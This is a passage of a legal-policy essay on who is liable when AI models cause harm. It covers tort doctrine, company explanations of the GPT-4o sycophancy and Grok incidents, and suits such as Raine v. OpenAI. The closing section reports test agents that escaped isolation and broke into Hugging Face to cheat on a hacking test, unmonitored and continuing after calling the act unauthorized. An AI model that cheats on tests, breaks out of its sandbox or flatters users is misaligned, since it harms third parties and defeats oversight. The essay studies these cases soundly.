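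Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do treat the decision to go ahead as careless, as the diet drug case shows. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it doesn't similarly tolerate releasing a model that might harm people in ways its makers can't control. In the cases he found, AI developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks a company that did would invite punitive damages.

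Ramakrishnan is right about what the law permits, but *Walters* gives Weil some support. Walters argued that OpenAI should not have released a model with a known, uncorrected fault, and Judge Cason rejected that argument without sending it to a jury. Her decision shows that a judge may be unwilling to accept a theory that would make releasing any language model negligent. A court might not do the same in a family's suit over a suicide, because the false statement in *Walters* harmed no one.

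### What strict liability might do to useful models

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would have to pay for all the harm their models do, while much of the benefit goes to other people. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm himself, it may train the model to refuse far too often. Weil proposes to address the general problem by subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. But a general subsidy wouldn't make the developer more willing to let its model answer questions about doses.

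He also argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programmes, and a disaster would cost $200 billion. Multiplying out his figures gives:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average harm to the public | Average loss to the developer if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
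| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public. Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic one, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion. The basic programme costs it $60 million on average, including liability, compared with $75 million for the advanced one.

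Negligence does somewhat better, because if courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can escape liability by spending $50 million, which is less than $60 million. Ramakrishnan also claims that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this. If courts required that programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Weil's punitive damages might help, since courts would impose them after smaller accidents, while the company could still pay. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough for harms this large, and that governments need to regulate developers before disasters happen.

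### Ball's doubts about suing over software

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is more sceptical of tort law in general. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he describes a "liability wall" that has long protected software companies. Tort law deals mostly with physical harm, software contracts disclaim liability, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a developer should meet. He credits this protection with much of America's recent innovation, and fears that broad liability could end it.

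An unsolved alignment problem makes the standard of care even harder to define. Walters lost on negligence partly because he couldn't say what a reasonable company would have done differently, and later claimants will often have the same difficulty because experts disagree about how to make models safe. But juries already weigh conflicting expert evidence when they decide whether surgeons and engineers were careful. Complaints about a missing filter, or the choice to market a chatbot to children, are also easier to decide because a jury can judge them without a theory of alignment.

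Ball doesn't expect the wall to last, and he considers several replacements. In one, a standards body or the companies themselves would set best practices, and any developer that followed them would be safe from liability. This would give companies a clear target, but it would also abolish the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, so nobody could sue if the whole industry lagged behind.

He is more attracted to contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each business customer, with terms that depend on the risk. A florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less, and in return developers would be immune from tort claims. He concedes that this wouldn't cover catastrophes, though he thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them. The contracts could provide compensation for outsiders, who would have no part in negotiating it. If a patient took the dose that the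 medication chatbot suggested, fell asleep at the wheel and hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian's compensation would depend on a contract between two other parties.

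## What do companies say about their failures, and how are those words used in court?

When a model fails in public, its developer usually explains within days what happened. The explanation is meant for customers, politicians or investors, but anyone who later sues the company will read it too.

### Five public explanations

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the chatbot began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI published a first explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In August, its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) discussed a different fault, safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

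In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

That autumn, Google had to explain why its models had invented criminal accusations against two American conservatives, the activist Robby Starbuck and Senator Marsha Blackburn. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports what the company told journalists, and Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reports what it told Blackburn.

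Anthropic's statement concerns possible future failures. The company had to describe the risks to investors in a filing with the US securities regulator before it could sell shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) summarises these risks.

| Company and event | Cause given | Words used | Who is at fault, on this account |
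|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o flatters users, April and May 2025 | Too much weight on short-term feedback from users | "Unintended side effects", then "the wrong call" | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: safeguards weaken in long conversations, August 2025 | Parts of the safety training may degrade | Systems "did not behave as intended" | Nobody in particular, though OpenAI promises repairs |
| xAI: Grok's posts, July 2025 | An update that brought back old instructions | "Deviate from its intended behavior" | xAI, which apologises |
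| Google: invented accusations, October and November 2025 | A fault that all language models share | "Hallucinations", "technical issues" | Partly users who enter misleading premises |
| Anthropic: possible future harm, October 2026 | Systems that act with less human oversight | "Take harmful actions independently" | Nobody yet |

Neither OpenAI nor xAI used the phrase "alignment problem" in these explanations, although OpenAI promised in April to "realign the model's behavior". But both described misalignment, because they said a model had not behaved as they intended. They differed much more in how they explained the cause.

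OpenAI could easily have presented the GPT-4o failure as an unsolved problem. It trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and some other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Rewarding an imperfect stand-in for the real aim is a well-known cause of misalignment, and nobody has a general solution to it.

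But OpenAI wrote mostly about its own decisions. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company then used ordinary fixes. It changed the model's written instructions on a Sunday night and then restored the previous version, which took about a day.

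The Grok failure had even less to do with the state of the science. According to Engadget, xAI traced it to a few lines of instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it answered extremists in kind. The faulty update was live for 16 hours. Grok was following instructions that somebody had written, but xAI wrote that the lines had steered it to "ignore its core values", which makes it sound as if the model went astray. xAI does deserve some credit for publishing the instructions.

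OpenAI's August post mentions two causes. Safety training weakened as a conversation grew, which is hard to explain and may be hard to repair. The classifier, a separate program that decides what to block, also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. A company can change a threshold, or add the filter that the medication chatbot lacked, without understanding why the model wrote the reply.

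### Google's "known issue"

Google came closest to the excuse that critics of the alignment label fear. Its vice-president for government affairs, Karan Bhatia, wrote to Blackburn that the false statements were "technical issues common to large-language models". Google's spokesperson told journalists that hallucinations were "a well-known issue" with all such models, and that the company disclosed and tried to reduce them.

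Google had a good reason to emphasise how common the fault was. Blackburn had accused the company of bias against conservatives, and Bhatia replied that the same thing happened when users typed in names associated with different political views. His reply doesn't explain why Google let the public put such questions to Gemma, the small model involved. Bhatia wrote that Gemma was a tool for developers to adapt and was not designed as a factual assistant, and that problems arise when users enter a misleading premise. He therefore attributed the failure to the technology, to people using the wrong product and to the wording of their questions.

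Senator Blackburn wrote to Google that someone had asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape, and that it had answered with an invented story about a campaign in 1987. After Google replied, Blackburn (2025) sent a second letter, which rejected the idea that hallucinations were unavoidable and called the episode "a catastrophic failure of oversight" of a model with more than 200 million downloads. She was angry and the false story was about her, so her reaction alone can't show how most listeners would respond. Google also went beyond citing a technical limit and removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers.

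### A warning written for investors

Anthropic warned in its filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

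The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages that Ortutay describes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and calls them the wildest in history. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a prosaic matter and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

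If a company leaves an important risk out of its share prospectus and its shares later collapse, shareholders can sue it for misleading them. A long list of risk factors protects it against that claim, so its lawyers have good reason to include almost everything. The list doesn't protect the company against someone its model injures. A patient who asks the model about her tablets hasn't read the prospectus, so the list doesn't warn her. Her lawyer probably has read it, and can quote it as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

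### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published its August post on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself on 11 April 2025 at the age of 16. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), his parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say it gave him information about methods of suicide and urged him to hide his plans from his family.

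The plaintiffs make seven claims, including strict liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn. They blame features such as a memory that stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. They allege that OpenAI chose these features to make users emotionally dependent.

OpenAI's public position was that its systems had not behaved as intended. The Raines reject the alignment label. They write that Adam's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate choices, and that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed".

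That admission could support a claim for a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the intended design. But the parents want a jury to see a company that put growth before safety, and an unintended malfunction sounds more like bad luck. Both accounts can be partly true, since OpenAI may have deliberately made its model warm and agreeable without wanting the consequences for a suicidal boy.

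OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, and its main defences had little to do with how models work:

- Misuse. PC Gamer quotes its claim that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
- Causation. According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, OpenAI argued that a full reading of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Ramakrishnan notes that it also alleged an existing mental illness.
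- Reasonable care. OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed.

It also invoked Section 230, which fits awkwardly here because the replies came from OpenAI's own model and not from other users.

### Public words against pleaded words

The Raines' lawyers can set OpenAI's earlier publications against each of these defences. Against "unforeseeable use", they can cite OpenAI's statement in August that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, which implies that it foresaw such conversations. But OpenAI also wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That would give some support to an argument that, when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it did not expect a teenager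 to rely on the chatbot for months.

The claim about testing is open to a similar challenge. OpenAI admitted in August that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. If its mental health tests used short conversations, GPT-4o could have passed them, as OpenAI claims, but a jury may wonder how thorough the tests were.

The May post on sycophancy is weaker evidence for Adam's parents than it looks. It concerns an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, so the "wrong call" was not a decision about the version he used. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that its staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. That admission is more useful to the parents, but they would need internal documents to find out when those discussions began.

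OpenAI does not say in any of these defences that alignment is unsolved and that nobody could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan's search found no other developer that had done so. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied on free speech and denied that its app was a product. The closest example in court may be the terms of use in *Walters*, where OpenAI attributed errors to the nature of machine learning. However, those terms served as evidence that OpenAI had warned people.

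To plead that nobody knows how to prevent a dangerous behaviour, a company has to admit that the behaviour is dangerous and that it released the model anyway. It can argue misuse or causation without admitting either, because those arguments focus on the user. If the alignment label shifts responsibility at present, it probably does so more in the press and in politics than in pleadings.

### When the states sue

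State governments have built their own cases around OpenAI's public statements. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Such a law lets a state challenge what a company told its customers without first settling whether a chatbot is a product. *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) also alleges that ChatGPT is a public nuisance and that Altman is personally liable.

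Florida's basic allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it knew otherwise. The state points to advertisements in which people rely on the chatbot to run a farm, repair cars and manage their health, and alleges that they don't mention the chatbot's mistakes. Altman promoted a later model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". To counter such claims, the state cites a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45 per cent of answers about the news. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves.

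One of the statements that Florida treats as marketing is OpenAI's claim, on a web page called "How we think about safety and alignment", that safety is "core to our mission". Alignment language can therefore be used against a company as a promise as well as an admission. OpenAI could reply that this claim is too general for any customer to rely on. Courts often excuse vague boasts, but they are less likely to excuse a specific assurance to parents that the chatbot is safe for teenagers.

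On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the suits are identical. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

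They also allege that OpenAI kept up a façade of safety. For example, they say it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They describe sycophancy as a way of keeping users engaged, whereas OpenAI had described it as a side effect. They cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face intrusion to support their claim that AI agents may commit computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests such agents.

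A company accused of deception can defend itself by pointing out that it called alignment unsolved, but only if it told its customers. If the medication company tells researchers that nobody can make its chatbot fully safe but tells patients they can trust it with their prescriptions, its statement to researchers is strong evidence that it misled patients.

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

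Those warnings show that the leaders recognise a danger, but not that any particular business practice is unlawful. Private claimants under the California law must also show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the catastrophe hasn't happened. An organisation can sometimes count the money it spent responding to the practice as its loss.

### Which statements a jury may hear

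Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, because the other side can't cross-examine a document. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can't raise that objection when the other side quotes the party's own words, since it has no need to cross-examine itself. So a company's blog posts, system cards and securities filings can generally go before a jury if they are relevant, even if the company thought they were flattering when it published them.

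The federal rules also cover what employees say about matters within their jobs while they still work for the company. A safety researcher's internal message that a model isn't ready could therefore count against the developer. California's rule is narrower and mostly covers people with authority to speak for the company, so in a California state court the same message might have to be admitted under a different rule.

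A public statement of this kind doesn't bind the company, which can call witnesses to explain or even contradict it. But the company normally can't later dispute an admission it made in its formal answer to a complaint. This gives a developer another reason to keep the alignment label out of its pleadings, even if its researchers use it elsewhere.

### Repairs after the event

Companies tend to repair a product after somebody is hurt. A week after the August post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to more careful "reasoning" models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described an update that helps the chatbot notice danger building up over time. The Raines would want a jury to consider why OpenAI hadn't made these changes earlier.

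Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how a claimant can use changes a company makes after an injury. If a change would have made the injury less likely, the claimant can't use it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Lawmakers didn't want companies to put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

The rule has an exception that matters for the alignment label. If a company disputes that a precaution was feasible, a claimant can use a later repair to show that it was. Suppose the medication company installs its filter a month after a patient is injured. Ordinarily, she couldn't mention the filter to a federal jury as proof of a bad design. But if the company argues that the injury was an alignment failure that nobody could have prevented, it has disputed feasibility, and she can use the filter as evidence that prevention was possible.

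California's rule excludes evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the Supreme Court of California held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The judges thought a mass producer would be foolish to leave a product unrepaired and risk many more injuries just to keep evidence out of one trial.

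The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service therefore also affects what evidence juries in San Francisco may hear. If it is a product, juries deciding the strict liability claims may hear about the parental controls, but if it is a service, only negligence remains and the rule will usually exclude that evidence.

Many federal courts admit a company's analysis of what went wrong but exclude the changes it then made, because an investigation usually doesn't count as a repair. In a suit over the sycophantic update, a federal judge might let a jury read OpenAI's account of why it missed the problem but strike out the list of improvements that follows. The exclusion covers only repairs made after the claimant's injury, so someone hurt in June 2026 could freely refer to the update that OpenAI made in May.

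### What knowledge costs a company

Evidence that a company knew of a danger helps an injured person most in a claim about missing warnings. A company's own description of a fault makes it easy to show that the risk was known, which is one way to satisfy California's *Anderson* rule. It is usually difficult to show when the company learned of the risk. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. It could have warned the Raines if it learned this in 2024, but the admission is of little use to them if it learned this by studying Adam's conversations after his death.

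Knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. The usual American standard, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires conduct that is outrageous because of an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". In California the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary balance of probabilities. A company is liable for punitive damages only if one of its senior people committed, authorised or approved the wrongdoing.

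This helps to explain why the Raines sued Altman personally. They allege that he brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by one day, cut months of planned safety testing to a week and overruled staff who asked for more time. If they can prove this, that would connect the decision to the company's leadership. The choice of claims also matters, because California generally allows punitive damages in a survival action, which continues the dead person's own claim, but not in the family's claim for wrongful death.

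In such a case, a developer that carefully disclosed a danger can look much like one that carelessly said nothing. A developer that tests for a danger, finds it and publishes the finding creates a record of what it knew. The same record may show that the company was careful, as in *Walters*, where the judge gave OpenAI credit for its warnings and its work on hallucination. But the developer can't know in advance how a jury will interpret the record.

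### A reason not to look

Ramakrishnan considers the incentive to remain ignorant one of the most serious weaknesses of tort law as a way of governing AI. A company that investigates its product may produce the proof that the product causes harm, and evidence that the company knew could expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same incentive. He thinks it is more dangerous with AI because regulators in many other industries require manufacturers to test and report, and because society depends so heavily on AI developers to discover what their models might do.

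The medication chatbot shows how tempting it can be for a company not to look for danger. Suppose its maker has never studied the conversation logs, and only one in ten injured patients can prove that the chatbot was involved. The company then pays for one injury a year, or $200,000. If it studies the logs, publishes the results and installs the filter, it pays $1 million a year for the filter. It could also pay $500,000 for the two or three injuries that still happen each year, because every victim can now prove her case. Patients would suffer $1.5 million less harm a year, but the company's annual costs would rise from $200,000 to as much as $1.5 million.

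Strict liability wouldn't remove the problem. Ramakrishnan points out that it makes evidence of causation even more damaging to the company, because causation is all a victim has left to prove. In his example, a developer can either let anyone download a dangerous model or offer it only through its own servers, which keep records. If a criminal uses the downloaded version in an attack, the victims will struggle to prove which model he used. The riskier release is therefore safer for the developer under strict liability, whereas in a negligence case a jury can at least hold the choice of release against the developer.

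Lawsuits also uncover information. Claimants who have to prove carelessness search company files for warnings that managers ignored, and the allegations about Altman are an example of what they look for. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start vehicle recalls. But lawyers search for documents after someone has been hurt, and they can't find the results of tests that a company never ran.

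### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws to discourage developers from staying ignorant of harms. If a victim later won in court, a developer would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or to take reasonable steps to do so. It would also owe them if it hadn't hired competent and independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers of a developer without such investigators would have to pay from their own pockets. He would also consider penalties, or personal liability for directors and officers, if a developer had left out a precaution that a comparable rival used and the omission plausibly led to the catastrophe.

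On the figures above, the company pays $200,000 if it doesn't look and up to $1.5 million if it does, so with extra damages, the one patient who can prove her case would have to receive more than seven and a half times her loss. That may be constitutional. But if only one patient in twenty could prove the link, she would have to receive more than fifteen times her loss, which courts would probably strike down. Extra damages are therefore least effective when harm is hardest to trace, which is also when a company gains most from not looking.

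The law could also protect the investigation. In American aviation, claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash in a suit for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's analysis of a failure out of court while still letting the injured person use the conversation logs and test results. The rule would have to be narrow, because if it covered everything a developer wrote about its model's faults, patients would lose much of the evidence they now rely on, and the company could disclose a danger without having to do anything about it.

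Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem, because people who fear paying for a harm will always have some reason not to discover it. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate the risks of their models, and should give officials or independent experts the power to check that work before anyone is hurt.

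## Who answers when a model under test breaks into another company's systems?

Testing a model for dangers can itself cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had deliberately left off safeguards that would normally stop them from trying. It meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, but hundreds of AI agents running on them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

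When a chatbot user sues, OpenAI can reply that the user ignored its warnings or broke its terms. Hugging Face was not using the models, had not agreed to any terms for the test and did not know it was happening. OpenAI has no user to blame here, so its explanation of why the models misbehaved matters more than in the chatbot cases.

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed the records of its hacking tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins.

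### Misaligned, rogue or badly tested

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In its longer August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI used the alignment label, saying that the models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

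OpenAI also blamed itself in the August post, writing, "This incident should never have occurred." Some of its internal tests lacked the safeguards it uses for customers. One team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, and OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

Much of the press used more dramatic language. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word "rogue" to the company, although neither of OpenAI's posts contains it. Fortune (2026) wrote of "a multistep plot of its own creation".

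Experts quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* blamed the people who designed the test. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said the designers had rewarded success, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated the models. He compared the models to a dog sent to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. He said the dog will go to the park if the easiest ball to find is there, and nobody would say it had gone rogue.

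Buckley and OpenAI largely agree about what happened. A model that cheats to pass a test is pursuing an imperfect stand-in for what its makers wanted, which is a standard form of misalignment. But OpenAI's label draws attention to the model, and Buckley's description to the people who failed to contain it.

Meta and Anthropic each attributed their incidents to a "misconfiguration". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access when some test environments were connected. A model told this might well treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. That explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI published reasoning in which one of its agents called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and kept looking for a solution.

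"Misconfiguration" is the most damaging of these words in a negligence case, even though it makes a break-in sound minor, because it means that a person set something up wrongly.

### Did anyone intend it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly be guilty. But a prosecutor would have to charge OpenAI or someone who works there, and there is no sign that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

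Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies intended the break-ins (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). He thinks that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention would be hard to attribute to its developer.

The label makes no difference to this defence. Nobody at the company wanted the break-in, whether the model was misaligned or rogue, or the test was badly designed or misconfigured. A developer could make the same argument without mentioning alignment.

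Cohen and colleagues see a possible way around this problem in the part of the statute that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They suggest that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and even a restricted internet connection could count as reckless. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage under that provision, and the access must still be intentional.

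The two precedents they cite share a limit, because both defendants meant to reach the computers they harmed. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent customers' cars a software update that caused damage.

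Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway. Criminal lawyers often define recklessness more broadly, as consciously ignoring a substantial risk. OpenAI's attempt to isolate the models shows that it saw some risk but also tried to contain it.

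Prosecutors have so far shown little interest in testing these arguments. An executive order of June 2026 directs them to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But in September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". By late that month the FBI had announced no investigation.

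British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent, and raises the question of whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

### If an employee had done it

Weil writes that OpenAI would be liable if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

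An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. Suppose OpenAI had given a human tester a set of hacking puzzles, and he had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI could argue that the break-in was not part of his job, but employers are often liable even for methods they forbade, as long as the employee was trying to do the work they gave him. They are much more likely to escape liability if he was pursuing his own purposes.

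If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the way an agent's behaviour was described would affect whether the company was liable. Calling the agent "rogue" would help the company, because a rogue employee acts for himself. Comparing it to Buckley's dog, which is only trying to fetch the ball, would support holding the company liable.

Hugging Face's lawyers would quote OpenAI's July post, which said the models were "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". That sounds like an overzealous employee. OpenAI's lawyers would quote its August post, which called the models' actions misaligned with their tasks and reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks to help the others. This is one of the few cases where the alignment label itself could change who pays.

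The argument is hypothetical for now, because an AI agent is not an employee. The law treats the agent as something OpenAI operates, and OpenAI is liable only for its own conduct. A company can therefore reduce its liability for the same break-in by replacing a human tester with a thousand agents.

That result is hard to defend. One reason for making employers pay is that a business should bear the typical risks of the work it profits from, and this applies equally to work done by AI agents. But employer liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and a machine can't owe anyone a duty. Courts could deal with this by asking, as Ramakrishnan suggests for his malfunction doctrine, whether the act would have been seriously unlawful if a person had done it, which a break-in clearly would be.

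### Was the test careless?

Without employer liability, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI itself was careless. The August post could hurt OpenAI most on that question.

OpenAI left some safeguards off because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But watching the agents during the test wouldn't have spoiled it. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on many of its most important training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. According to the August post, the monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running.

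That covers much of a negligence claim. The precaution existed inside the company, probably cost little compared with the harm, and by OpenAI's own account would have worked in time. OpenAI could reply that its estimate refers to the system it was using in August, after it had studied the attack, and that a weaker version in early July might have missed the signs. Even an alert might not have helped, because OpenAI had been slow to act on the signs that one team saw in May.

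It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed the break-in. OpenAI wrote that its security team detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The Attorney General of California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI says its team detected the activity.

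The alignment label explains only part of what happened. Nobody fully knows how to train a model never to cheat, so the agents' attempt to cheat may well be an instance of that unsolved problem. But the lack of monitoring was an ordinary lapse, like the missing filter in the medication chatbot.

Hugging Face might still lose, because negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Its losses are probably mostly staff time, investigation and replacing secrets the agents exposed. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California ruled that businesses could not recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area, because the leak hadn't damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its systems, but a judge might disagree.

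The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the cost of investigating a hack, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that a victim could sue under it. But the victim would have to prove that the access was intentional, and the statute expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore have to prove intent to recover its losses, since negligence law may not cover them.

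The law professor Paul Ohm, who testified at a Senate hearing on the incident, thinks product liability might apply (Liu (2026) reports his views in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But such a claim could be difficult because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. Ohm also wants lawmakers to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, though even that rule might not help Hugging Face.

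In comments to Tucker, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. He meant that their liability should depend on what they knew and what precautions they took. But a tiger's owner is liable even if he locked the cage, as in Weil's example. The owner of an ordinary dog that runs out of an open gate and causes an accident is usually liable only if he was careless. Nelson's argument therefore fits the rule for dogs, and a claimant who wanted the rule for tigers would have to persuade a court that a hacking model without its usual safeguards is dangerous enough to justify it.

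### Why surprise works only once

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". A lack of precedent can help a defendant in court, because negligence covers only foreseeable harm. Calo told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that OpenAI could make this argument but later defendants could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident, Calo said, "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

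The defence is weak even for OpenAI, because an event can be unprecedented and still foreseeable. A company that puts a model in an isolated environment has already considered that the model might do harm outside it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, another professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that researchers had been warning of this scenario for some time. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

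The complaint also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The incidents OpenAI knew about before July would be the most damaging to it. Its agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, but that came to light only after the Hugging Face break-in, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

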